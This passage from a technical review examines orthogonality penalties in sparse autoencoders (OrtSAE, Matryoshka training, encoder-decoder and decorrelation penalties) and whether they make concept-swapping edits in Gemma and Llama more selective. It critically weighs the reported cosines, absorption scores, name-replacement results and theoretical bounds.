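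Sparsity is one of the assumptions that can single out one dictionary, as it did for concepts A and B, which mostly occurred alone. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a general version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Assume that every state is a sum of at most $K$ features, that every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and that the directions are distinct enough that the activations can be recovered from the state. Then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces the states exactly, and any smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ features on some inputs to do so. None of these conditions requires the directions to be perpendicular. Features that always occur together still cannot be separated.

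The researchers tested this theory's implications on two models that turn texts into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. Paulo and Belrose found matches for 30–42% of features in SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The higher rate here may not mean the features are more stable, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a match and the two studies used different models.

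Peng and colleagues applied SAEs and principal component analysis to five collections of text. Principal component analysis always produces perpendicular directions with uncorrelated activations, so it fully satisfies both kinds of penalty. Pairs of collections had 26–59% of their SAE features in common, but mostly none of their principal components, and never more than 15%. Directions that reflect lasting concepts should reappear in new data, and the perpendicular, uncorrelated directions in this study mostly didn't.

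### Perpendicular directions that lead to the same output

Even when orthogonal directions in one layer represent the right concepts, their geometry doesn't determine how an edit changes the output, because later layers can combine them. Suppose a model represents "beard" along (1, 0) and "necktie" along (0, 1), and a unit in the next layer adds the two values to the score for the word "man", making that word more likely. Raising either concept by 1 leaves the other unchanged but raises the score for "man" by 1. If the model mentions neckties more often when it writes about men, raising "beard" also makes it mention neckties more often.

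Orthogonal directions don't guarantee additivity either. Suppose the unit responds only to the amount by which the sum of the two readings exceeds 1. Starting from a state with neither concept, raising beard or necktie alone by 1 leaves the "man" score unchanged, but raising both by 1 increases it by 1. So the angles between directions don't imply near-perfect additivity like that in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. Miller and colleagues have a theorem about interference in the output itself.

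## Adding an orthogonality penalty to a sparse autoencoder

Ordinary SAE training can leave features overlapping far more than the space requires. In a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature averaged 0.354. For the same number of random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average would be about 0.09. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) attribute the excess to absorption and composition, which both make feature directions overlap. They reason that penalising this overlap would reduce both problems.

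### Penalising each feature's nearest neighbour

OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with one extra term in its training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}} + \gamma L_{\text{orth}}.$$

The term $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives features that have stopped activating, and BatchTopK already controls sparsity. The new term is

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} \Big( \max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2.$$

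At each training step, the procedure randomly divides the features into $K$ chunks, $C_1$ to $C_K$. For each feature, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any other feature in the same chunk and squares it. It then averages the squared values.

Suppose a feature has cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with the others in its chunk. It contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the average, and the penalty pushes it away from only its nearest neighbour. Once that cosine falls below 0.4, the penalty applies to the second neighbour instead. Miller and colleagues penalise all pairs of features. The nearest-neighbour version focuses on large overlaps, which training can reduce, and mostly ignores the small ones that are unavoidable when many features share a space.

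Comparing every pair among 65,536 features would take about 2.1 billion cosines per step, while comparing pairs only within eight chunks of 8,192 features takes about 270 million. Because the chunk size stays fixed as the dictionary grows, the number of cosines grows in proportion to the number of features. Any two features share a chunk in about one step out of eight, or roughly 30,000 times over training, so a large overlap is unlikely to go unpenalized for long.

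The penalty misses negative overlaps because it uses the highest signed cosine. Two features with a cosine of −0.8 incur no penalty from each other as long as each has some neighbour with a positive cosine, yet raising one by a unit would lower the reading along the other's direction by 0.8. Using absolute values would let the penalty count negative overlaps too.

Korznikov and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 0.25 and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between 25 and 130. They also trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, with an L0 of 70.

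### Less overlap, but little change in the editing scores

Besides BatchTopK, the layer-20 comparisons include an older ReLU design and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once instead of using an orthogonality penalty.

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Mean highest cosine | Composition | Absorption | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
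| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

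On Gemma, the penalty cut the mean highest cosine similarity by about two-thirds, from 0.354 to 0.112, and absorption by more than half, from 0.220 to 0.095. It lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. But the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score, which depends on removing one concept without damaging another, rose only from 0.308 to 0.322.

That gain of 0.014 is too small to trust. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by 0.031 for the difference to exceed noise when the test removes ten features, and by 0.086 when it removes 500. The gain on Llama, 0.048, falls between those thresholds, but Chanin calculated them for Gemma. The thresholds also cover only the noise from repeating the test on one SAE, and variation between training runs could add more.

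At layer 12, OrtSAE improved SCR by 6% and scored slightly higher than BatchTopK on targeted probe perturbation. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL, which swaps one fact, such as a city's continent, while trying to preserve others. This is only weak evidence that the penalty makes no difference to edits, because RAVEL scores barely change even when feature directions change a lot. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper by the same team, found that SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL when their feature directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

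Some of the other improvements follow almost directly from the penalty. To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions, with a quarter as many features and about four active at a time. The composition score is high if this second SAE can rebuild the original directions from shared parts. Nearly perpendicular directions have few shared parts, whatever they mean, so even a dictionary of random directions should get a low composition score, which counts as good.

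The claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features has a similar weakness. It means that 9% of OrtSAE's features had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK feature, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's features when checked against OrtSAE's. A random direction's highest similarity to any BatchTopK feature would typically be only about 0.09, so a meaningless feature would also count as distinct. Absorption is better evidence because the test for it uses words with known first letters.

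A few examples suggest how less absorption could help with editing. One BatchTopK feature was active only on the word "Queen", but its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE features, one for that word and one for royal titles. Removing the BatchTopK feature would therefore also remove some of the general idea of royalty. Another BatchTopK feature, for "jaw", split into OrtSAE features for the word "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". The researchers chose BatchTopK features that OrtSAE features could reconstruct almost exactly, and they didn't test editing any of them.

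### How well the comparison isolates the penalty

OrtSAE and BatchTopK were trained on the same data in the same order with the same hyperparameters, so comparing them is an ablation of the penalty, whose weight is 0.25 in OrtSAE and 0 in BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues report no results for other weights. A weaker penalty might have been enough, or a stronger one might have improved the editing scores.

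The researchers did vary the number of chunks, which gives an indirect idea of the effect of penalty strength. A feature shares a chunk with its true nearest neighbour a quarter of the time with four chunks, but only one time in 64 with 64 chunks. As the number of chunks rose from four to 64, the mean highest cosine rose from about 0.10 to 0.20 and absorption from about 0.15 to 0.20. Explained variance stayed at 0.77–0.78. They didn't report editing scores for these runs.

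The penalty takes little extra computation. In a variant that applied it only every fifth step, at five times the strength, training took 11% longer than BatchTopK when using eight chunks and 4% longer when using 64. The 64-chunk setting leaves more overlap than the main results have.

Some of the overlap that OrtSAE removes may come from a low L0. All the published OrtSAE runs had an L0 of 130 or less, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that cosines in Gemma-2-2B rise sharply once L0 falls below about 200. Raising L0 might therefore remove some of the overlap without a penalty, and a fair test would compare the penalty with a higher L0.

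### Matryoshka training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the hidden state on their own. Their main SAEs had nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

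where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

With this setup, absorption raises the training loss. Suppose "starts with E" is in the smallest dictionary, "elephant" is only in the largest, and the model represents the letter and the animal along perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "elephant", the small dictionary can't represent the animal, so its squared error is 1. If "elephant" absorbs the letter and "starts with E" switches off, the small dictionary's error rises to 2. The large dictionary's error is zero either way. Training therefore favours keeping "starts with E" active, so the "elephant" feature doesn't have to include the letter. The two feature directions end up nearly perpendicular without any penalty on their angle.

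On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, absorption was 0.05 with Matryoshka training and 0.49 with BatchTopK. Representing a first letter took one feature on average with Matryoshka training and three with BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in hidden states, and BatchTopK explained 72%. Bussmann and colleagues estimate that Matryoshka training took about 50% longer, though Korznikov and colleagues measured an increase of 15%.

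In the layer-20 results, OrtSAE has the lowest cosines, but Matryoshka has the least absorption and the highest SCR scores. In both language models, ranking the four SAEs from least to most absorption gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest SCR, but ranking them by cosine does not. This suggests that the penalty helps with editing mainly by reducing absorption, and that separating the directions further adds little.

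However, four designs and one flawed test can't establish that. Matryoshka's SCR lead over BatchTopK, 0.077 on Gemma and 0.088 on Llama, is probably more than noise. But across variants of Chanin's artificial data, the correlation between SCR and how accurately an SAE recovered the true directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. SCR also removes a fixed number of features, which may favour an SAE that uses fewer features per concept. A full edit-effect table would show whether Matryoshka features are more selective.

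Matryoshka training can itself mix a specific concept into a more general one. In the example above, suppose 10% of the words that start with E are "elephant". The small dictionary can then lower its average error on words that start with E from 0.10 to 0.09 by adding a tenth of the "elephant" direction to "starts with E". Raising "starts with E" would then also add a little "elephant".

*Feature Hedging* (2025) studies this kind of mixing, called hedging, in SAEs with too few features. In one experiment, a second feature occurred 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent. A narrow SAE with a weak L1 penalty mixed the two, but one with a stronger penalty did not. An SAE with enough features for both learned them correctly. Korznikov and colleagues cite hedging as a reason to prefer OrtSAE, which has no small inner dictionaries, but they didn't measure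 hedging.

### Penalising the encoder and decoder together

OrtSAE constrains only the directions along which features write. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, penalise overlap between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED - \text{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2 - m}.$$

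Here $m$ is the number of features, and the numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of $ED$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much adding feature $j$ to the SAE's output changes the encoder's value for feature $i$, before any activation function. If all the off-diagonal entries were zero and the encoder were run on the SAE's own output, the presence of one feature would not affect the encoder's value for another.

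This condition allows similar concepts to keep similar directions. For example, decoder directions of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so OrtSAE's penalty would be 0.36 for each. With encoder directions of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the encoder–decoder penalty is zero. But this penalty protects only the SAE's own readings, not those of later layers in the language model.

Muchane and colleagues applied the penalty only to the top level of a hierarchical SAE. Each top-level feature, such as "dog", has a small SAE attached for more specific concepts, such as breeds. The hierarchical SAE had less absorption than a standard one, and the features it used for the same sentence in different languages were more similar.

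The penalty probably doesn't explain those gains. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the model's output word vectors with and without the penalty, then examined the features for words such as "Queen" and "Chicago". They saw no obvious advantage in interpretability or hierarchy and reported no scores. They had hoped the penalty would make features easier to combine, but are unsure whether it does. They kept it because it reduced the number of features that never activate.

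The penalty may have been too weak to do more. With 16,384 top-level features and a typical off-diagonal product of 0.1, the formula gives about 0.000006, which the researchers multiplied by a weight of 0.1. The result is negligible next to the reconstruction error, though the penalty could still move an inactive feature, which gets no training signal from reconstruction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a strong encoder–decoder penalty would do.

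### Penalising correlated activations

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, tested a decorrelation penalty on a single layer of 64 units. The layer learned from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, but didn't have to reconstruct them. The loss was

$$-\log \sum_j e^{-a_j} \;-\; \sum_j \log \text{Var}(a_j) \;+\; \|\text{Corr}(a) - I\|_F^2,$$

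where $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$. A low output means a good match, so the first term rewards having at least one unit that matches each image. The second term keeps every unit's output from becoming constant, and the third penalises correlation between units.

Oursland tested the terms separately, with three random seeds each. With only the first term, all 64 units stopped responding to differences between images. Adding the variance term kept them responsive but left them highly redundant. Their squared correlations added up to 1,875 out of a possible 4,032, or a typical correlation of about 0.68. The decorrelation penalty lowered the total to 29, or a typical correlation of about 0.08.

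This ablation isolates the effect of the penalty, but it measures the same quantity that the penalty minimises. The complete model recognised digits with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE, but the two models differed in much more than decorrelation. Oursland didn't test any edits, and it isn't obvious how one would make them. The model has no decoder to convert a change in a unit into an edit, and many units match whole digits, which can't occur together the way "beard" and "necktie" can.

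A small experiment suggests that decorrelating units can make them harder to interpret. *Training for Interpretability*, a personal blog essay, describes training a language model with about 30 million parameters on children's stories, with a penalty on correlation between its neurons that the essay calls an orthogonality penalty. At one setting, correlation fell by about 40%, but the neurons responded to a wider mix of contexts, and a score measuring this mixing was about 15% higher. Of 20 neurons inspected by hand, four clearly represented a single concept, compared with five in the ordinary model.

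A difference of one neuron means little, but the result fits the rotation argument that two uncorrelated activations can each mix colour and size. Keeping only the 10% most active neurons in each layer worked better, lowering the mixing score by about 30%, although roughly 35% of the neurons never activated.

### When similar directions are correct

OrtSAE penalizes an overlap between features whether SAE training created it or it exists in the language model. Sometimes the overlap comes from a shared concept, as with "Queen" and royal titles, and the SAE can give that concept its own feature. But if a model spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle in a plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and seven features, one for each day, can't all be perpendicular.

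*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a less strict rule called conditional orthogonality, based on research into how language models represent categories. Directions at different levels of a hierarchy should be perpendicular, but directions at the same level may overlap. For example, the direction for "dog" should be perpendicular to the one that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, but the directions that distinguish corgis and greyhounds needn't be perpendicular.

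The paper's own SAE picks the feature that best matches the hidden state, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. This discourages the SAE from representing the same information twice. The SAE does not penalise the angles between features, so similar features can remain in the dictionary.

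An orthogonality penalty could reduce an edit's side effects or create them, depending on how later layers read the activations. Suppose the model represents "corgi" and "greyhound" along directions 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), and a strong penalty pushes the corresponding features to 90° by rotating each of them 15° outwards. If later layers read "greyhound" by a dot product with the model's own direction for it, raising the "corgi" feature by 1 now raises that reading by 0.26 instead of 0.5. If later layers instead recover both activations exactly, an edit along the original "corgi" direction has no side effect, but the same edit along the rotated direction raises "corgi" by 1.12 and lowers "greyhound" by 0.30.

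The penalty may distort the decoder directions of rare concepts more than those of common ones. The reconstruction loss affects a feature's direction only on inputs where the feature is active, while the penalty can act at every step. If a feature is active on one token in a million, the reconstruction loss will rarely correct a shift caused by the penalty.

Artificial data with a known hierarchy would show such distortion most directly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures two errors on such data: how far the similarity between features at the same level departs from the truth, and how much features at different levels overlap when they shouldn't. An orthogonality penalty should reduce the second error, but if it is too strong, it will increase the first. The paper appeared before OrtSAE and didn't test it.

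In a real language model, one can use labelled examples to estimate directions for a few related concepts, then compare the cosines between those directions with the cosines between the matching features. If two concept directions have a cosine of 0.5 and their features have a cosine of 0.1, the penalty may have distorted the features. The labelled examples must be balanced, because concepts that occur together can otherwise inflate the cosine between their estimated directions. Checking reconstruction error on inputs that contain rare or closely related concepts also helps, since an average over all text could hide the damage.

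The edit-effect table should also include these related concepts. If equal increases in "corgi" lower "greyhound" with the penalty but not without it, the penalty has probably pushed the two directions too far apart. The table alone can't prove this, because breeds may be alternatives in the model, so that raising one lowers another. Repeating the comparison at several penalty weights would show whether the side effect grows with the weight.

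## Swapping one concept for another in a language model with near-orthogonal features

The OrtSAE results left it unclear whether reducing overlap makes edits more selective. Miller and colleagues addressed this in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. They made the same edits in four versions of a language model, one trained without an orthogonality penalty and three with increasingly strong ones. Each edit replaced one concept with another, such as one person's name with another's, while the model solved a maths problem.

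The researchers' motivation is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one of the mechanisms that produce a system's behaviour doesn't influence the others. For example, changing the rule that switches on a heater doesn't change how the heater warms the room. The principle suggests that replacing "Mike" with "Jason" in a language model shouldn't change how the model handles quantities and units. Because the principle doesn't involve angles, the researchers used a theorem and an experiment to connect it to orthogonality.

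### The penalty and the two training steps

The penalty covers every pair of features in the dictionary:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\|h\|^2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

The penalty squares each overlap, so negative overlaps count as much as positive ones, unlike in OrtSAE. To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features out of 65,536. If a step covered 16 examples, as the reported set-up suggests, any given pair of features was penalized about six times during training, compared with roughly 30,000 times for OrtSAE.

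The loss doesn't fix the lengths of the directions. Two directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5 add 0.25 to the sum. If both shrink to length 0.5, they add only 0.016, even though the angle between them is the same. The SAE can compensate for the shorter directions by doubling its activations. So unless training fixes the lengths some other way, a lower penalty doesn't prove that the angles are closer to 90°.

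Training had two steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned an existing TopK SAE, with 20 active features per token, on a large set of maths word problems. They did this four times, with $\lambda$ set to 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$.
2. They froze each decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the language model around it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights.

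After the second step, the later layers receive only the SAE's output, so there is no reconstruction error to add back when making an edit. The model has also had a chance to adapt to the dictionary.

The penalty did little visible harm. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, didn't differ significantly between the four models. Another language model was given a description of a feature and five pieces of text, and it picked the matching text 37–47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The penalty made no significant difference to this result. The reported features also kept the same position in the dictionary at every penalty strength, so "Mike" had the same feature number in all four models.

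### A bound on the gap between the intended and actual output

The theorem assumes that the hidden state is a weighted sum of concept directions, $h = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ lists the concepts' strengths. The correct output depends on $Az$, where the matrix $A$ turns concept strengths into output scores. But the model estimates each concept's strength by taking the dot product of $h$ with that concept's direction, so it works with $Gz$ instead of $z$, where $G$ is the matrix of dot products between all pairs of directions. If the directions were perpendicular, $G$ would equal the identity matrix $I$ and the estimates would be exact.

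Now add $\delta$ to one concept. Let $y$ be the output probabilities that should result and $\hat{y}$ the model's actual ones. For $m$ directions of length 1, averaging over which concept one edits,

$$\text{average of } \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\, \mathbb{E}\|(G - I)z\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2 \delta^2 (m-1)\mu.$$

The term with $(G-I)z$ is the interference present before the edit, and the term with $\delta^2$ is the interference the edit adds. The coherence $\mu$ is the average squared cosine between different directions, so $(m-1)\mu$ is the total squared spillover of a typical edit of strength 1. The factor $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can amplify a change in the readings.

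The bound becomes simpler if each input activates $K$ concepts chosen uniformly at random, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{average of } \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2 (m-1)\mu \,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2).$$

Lower coherence therefore tightens the upper bound on the mismatch, but at the dictionary size used in the experiments the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful. By the Welch bound, $(m-1)\mu$ is at least 27.4 for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. With $\|A\| = 1$, $K = 20$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the right-hand side is at least 288, but the squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2.

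Choosing a smaller $\|A\|$ doesn't help, because it also weakens the edit. Under the same assumptions, the squared size of the intended change in the output is at most $\tfrac{1}{4}\|A\|^2\delta^2$. The edit's part of the bound is at least $13.7\,\|A\|^2\delta^2$, about 55 times as large. So even with the best possible dictionary, the theorem can't rule out that an edit's side effects exceed its intended effect.

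Miller and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 12 features in 8 dimensions, where the bound is much tighter. They compared dictionaries with coherences of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855, and the mismatch was smaller at low coherence. In the dictionary with the lowest coherence, the total squared spillover is only 11 × 0.071 ≈ 0.8.

### How well the assumptions fit

The assumption that the state is a sum of SAE features fits the experiment well, because the SAE sits inside the model. The assumption of a linear readout fits less well, because fourteen more layers process the state after the edit, and they need not read a concept along the direction that writes it. These layers may also remove some interference, which the theorem doesn't allow for. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* explains that if networks compute with features in superposition, they must correct interference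 noise while preserving the signal.

It also leaves out the TopK step, which would discard small false readings if one ran the SAE again on the edited state. The researchers changed activations after TopK, so the edit didn't push any other feature out of the top 20 at that position.

The least realistic assumption is that concepts are random and independent. In a word problem about Mike, features for male names, "he" and "his" are likely to occur together, and related features are also the most likely to overlap. Interference partly cancels when feature strengths average zero, but SAE activations are mostly positive. Suppose 20 active features each have strength 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with the same other feature. Their combined interference with it is typically about 0.45 if their signs are random, but 2 if they are all positive.

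### The claim that the features are unique

The paper first appeared in February 2026 as *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*. Its abstract stated that the penalty ensures a unique decomposition of each state into features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats this claim. The later version of the paper omits it from the abstract, and its discussion describes the method as a possible way to improve identifiability.

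The more cautious wording is right. The relevant theorem guarantees a unique decomposition into $K$ features if

$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. For 20 active features, every pair must have a cosine below 0.026. That is barely above the theoretical minimum of 0.020 for a dictionary of this size, and far below the 0.09 that a random direction's nearest neighbour would typically reach. If the largest cosine were 0.112, OrtSAE's average for nearest neighbours, the theorem would cover at most four active features. Decompositions may still be unique in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

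### Replacing Mike with Jason

For the main test, the researchers found 12 features that each stood for a male first name. They took 30 GSM8K problems about a man or boy and put each of the 12 names into each problem. In one problem, Mike sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he sends in a year.

Whenever the feature for the original name was active, they set it to zero and set the feature for another name to 200. With 12 original names, 11 replacements for each and 30 problems, this gave 3,960 cases. They then checked whether the answer was still correct, whether the old name had disappeared and whether the new one appeared.

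They chose an insertion value of 200 after trying eight values from 10 to 500. At 100 or more, the old name remained in at most 1% of outputs. At 200, the new name appeared in 62.2% of outputs without a penalty, and this rate rose with each increase in the penalty, reaching 74.9% at the strongest. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% for every combination of penalty and insertion value.

The rise from 62.2% to 74.9% shows that the edit reached its target more often. It isn't evidence of fewer side effects, because it measures the edit's effect on its own target, which is the diagonal of an edit-effect table. Some of the missing names may not be failed edits, because a model can answer the letter problem with "He writes 624 pages" without using a name. Comparing how often each model repeats the name without an edit would show how much this matters.

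In one swap that turned out differently from the others, the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature that was active on text about aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the right answer, 624. The later layers had apparently fitted the inserted concept into a place where a name was needed. The edit was impressively coherent, but nobody would predict "Aquaman" from the feature's description alone, which shows that a feature's effect depends on its context.

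### Did the penalty reduce side effects?

Two further scores compare the edited output with the unedited one. ROUGE-L recall is the share of words in the unedited text that appear in the same order in the edited text. If "Mike writes 6 pages per week" becomes "Jason writes 6 pages per week", five of the six words match, so recall is 0.83. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of active SAE features differs between the two outputs, with zero meaning no difference. A selective edit should have high recall and low divergence, but an edit that changed nothing would score best on both.

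| Score (95% interval) | No penalty | $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.746 (0.739–0.750) | 0.730 (0.723–0.735) | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) |
| Divergence | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) | 0.254 (0.252–0.257) | 0.235 (0.232–0.239) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |

The strongest penalty scored best on both measures, but the two weaker penalties scored worse than no penalty on both. That shouldn't happen if less overlap steadily reduces side effects. The improvement at the strongest setting is also only one percentage point of recall, and the two intervals overlap slightly.

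The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The 3,960 cases reuse the same 30 problems and 12 names, so they aren't independent. And with one Gemma model trained per penalty strength, the intervals can't include the variation between training runs.

The divergence scores have another weakness. The SAE with the strongest penalty used only about two-thirds as many features as the SAE with no penalty. When an SAE uses fewer features, two outputs may have a more similar mix of them even if the edit disturbed the text just as much.

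### Animals, locations and a second language model

The researchers repeated the test with five animals, such as "dog" and "rabbit", and five locations, such as "park" and "library". The datasets were small, with 16 animal problems and 7 location problems. The table shows how often the new concept appeared in the output:

| Insertion value | Animals, no penalty | Animals, strongest penalty | Locations, no penalty | Locations, strongest penalty |
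|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% | 48.7% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| 50 | 92.2% | 91.2% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 93.8% | 58.6% | 55.7% |
| 200 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| 300 | 79.7% | 91.2% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| 500 | 54.4% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 56.4% |

For animals, the penalty made the new concept less likely to appear at insertion values up to 50 and more likely from 100 upwards. One explanation is that the same insertion value produces a weaker edit in the penalised model, as it would if the penalty had shortened the feature directions. A weaker edit would do worse at low values and better at high ones, where the edit to the unpenalised model is already too strong. This explanation also fits the result at an insertion value of 10, where the old animal remained in 34.4% of outputs with the penalty and 14.7% without it.

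When each model uses its own best insertion value, the scores for animals differ only slightly, at 93.8% and 92.2%. For names, the researchers found similar results at insertion values of 100, 150, 200 and 300, so a mismatch in edit strength seems less likely to explain the whole gain, though it still could if the unpenalised model works best below 100.

Accuracy on the animal problems at an insertion value of 200 was 72.5% with the strongest penalty and 62.8% without one. The gap was larger at an insertion value of 10, where the edits were least effective, so the penalised model may simply have been better at these 16 problems.

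For locations, the new concept appeared less often with the strongest penalty at every insertion value. The researchers note that answers often don't need to mention the location. That explains why the rates are low in all four models, but not why they are lower with the penalty.

The strongest penalty raised recall, one of the two measures of side effects, from 0.761 to 0.819 on the animal problems and left it almost unchanged on the location problems. (The paper's text reports the recall gain for locations, but its tables show it for animals.) Divergence, the other measure, fell from 0.236 to 0.182 for locations and from 0.259 to 0.246 for animals, though the intervals for animals overlapped. Across names, animals and locations, the strongest penalty did better in five of six comparisons, which is modest evidence that it reduced side effects.

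The researchers repeated the name test on Llama 3.2 1B, with a 14,336-feature SAE after layer 12 of 16. On 180 cases, the new name appeared more often with each increase in the penalty. Every version of this model kept the old name in some outputs, but the two strongest penalties removed it significantly more often than the weakest penalty or no penalty. Accuracy looked somewhat lower with stronger penalties, but the difference was not significant. The similar trend in a second model makes it less likely that the gain for names was due to chance in a single training run.

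### Right angles or fewer features?

The loss of a third of the features suggests another explanation for the name results. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which doesn't target the angles between features. The penalty reduced the number of usable features from 16,384 to 1,699. A language model judged whether steering with a feature had moved the text towards the feature's described concept, and the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

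At the sparsity level where the researchers tested steering, the weight penalty barely changed the average absolute cosine between usable features, which was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 with it. They had expected the penalty to make the directions more orthogonal, but they attribute the gain to the removal of weak or redundant features.

The doubling is partly due to which features they counted. They sampled 300 features from each SAE and steered only with those that had a valid description, which was all 300 without the penalty but 185 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%. Still, the result shows that a penalty can improve steering without changing the average overlap, so an experiment on orthogonality needs to control for the number of usable features.

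Some evidence from Gemma itself also weighs against a strong link between angles and side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tested whether simple statistics could predict how 300 features in each of four language models behave when steered. Crowding among decoder directions was the leading predictor only in GPT-2-small. In Gemma-2-2B, with edits at layer 12, predictions were weaker and relied mainly on encoder geometry. That study used an ordinary SAE and didn't adapt the model around it, so its results may not carry over to Miller and colleagues' models.

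### A stricter test of the penalty

Edits to names can't show whether the penalty protects the reasoning, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on who is in it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A more demanding edit would change something the answer depends on. In the letter problem, replacing "twice a week" with "three times a week" should change the answer from 624 to 936 without changing Mike's name. Replacing the name should change only the name and leave the answer at 624. Together, the two edits would test whether each concept affects the parts of the output it should and no others.

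The test should also measure more of the other concepts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this in a small artificial model with known features. It removes or activates one feature at a time, then compares the change in the target with the average change across all other features. It also shows that measuring angles isn't enough, because a feature's direction can be correct even if its encoder never activates it when the concept is present. In the word problems, one could measure the other people, quantities, units and objects, and calculate selectivity from the results.

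Showing that orthogonality caused an improvement would require repeated training runs, matched edit strengths, and a comparison SAE with a similar number of usable features. Reporting the feature directions' lengths, dot products, and cosines would show whether the penalty had changed the angles between them.

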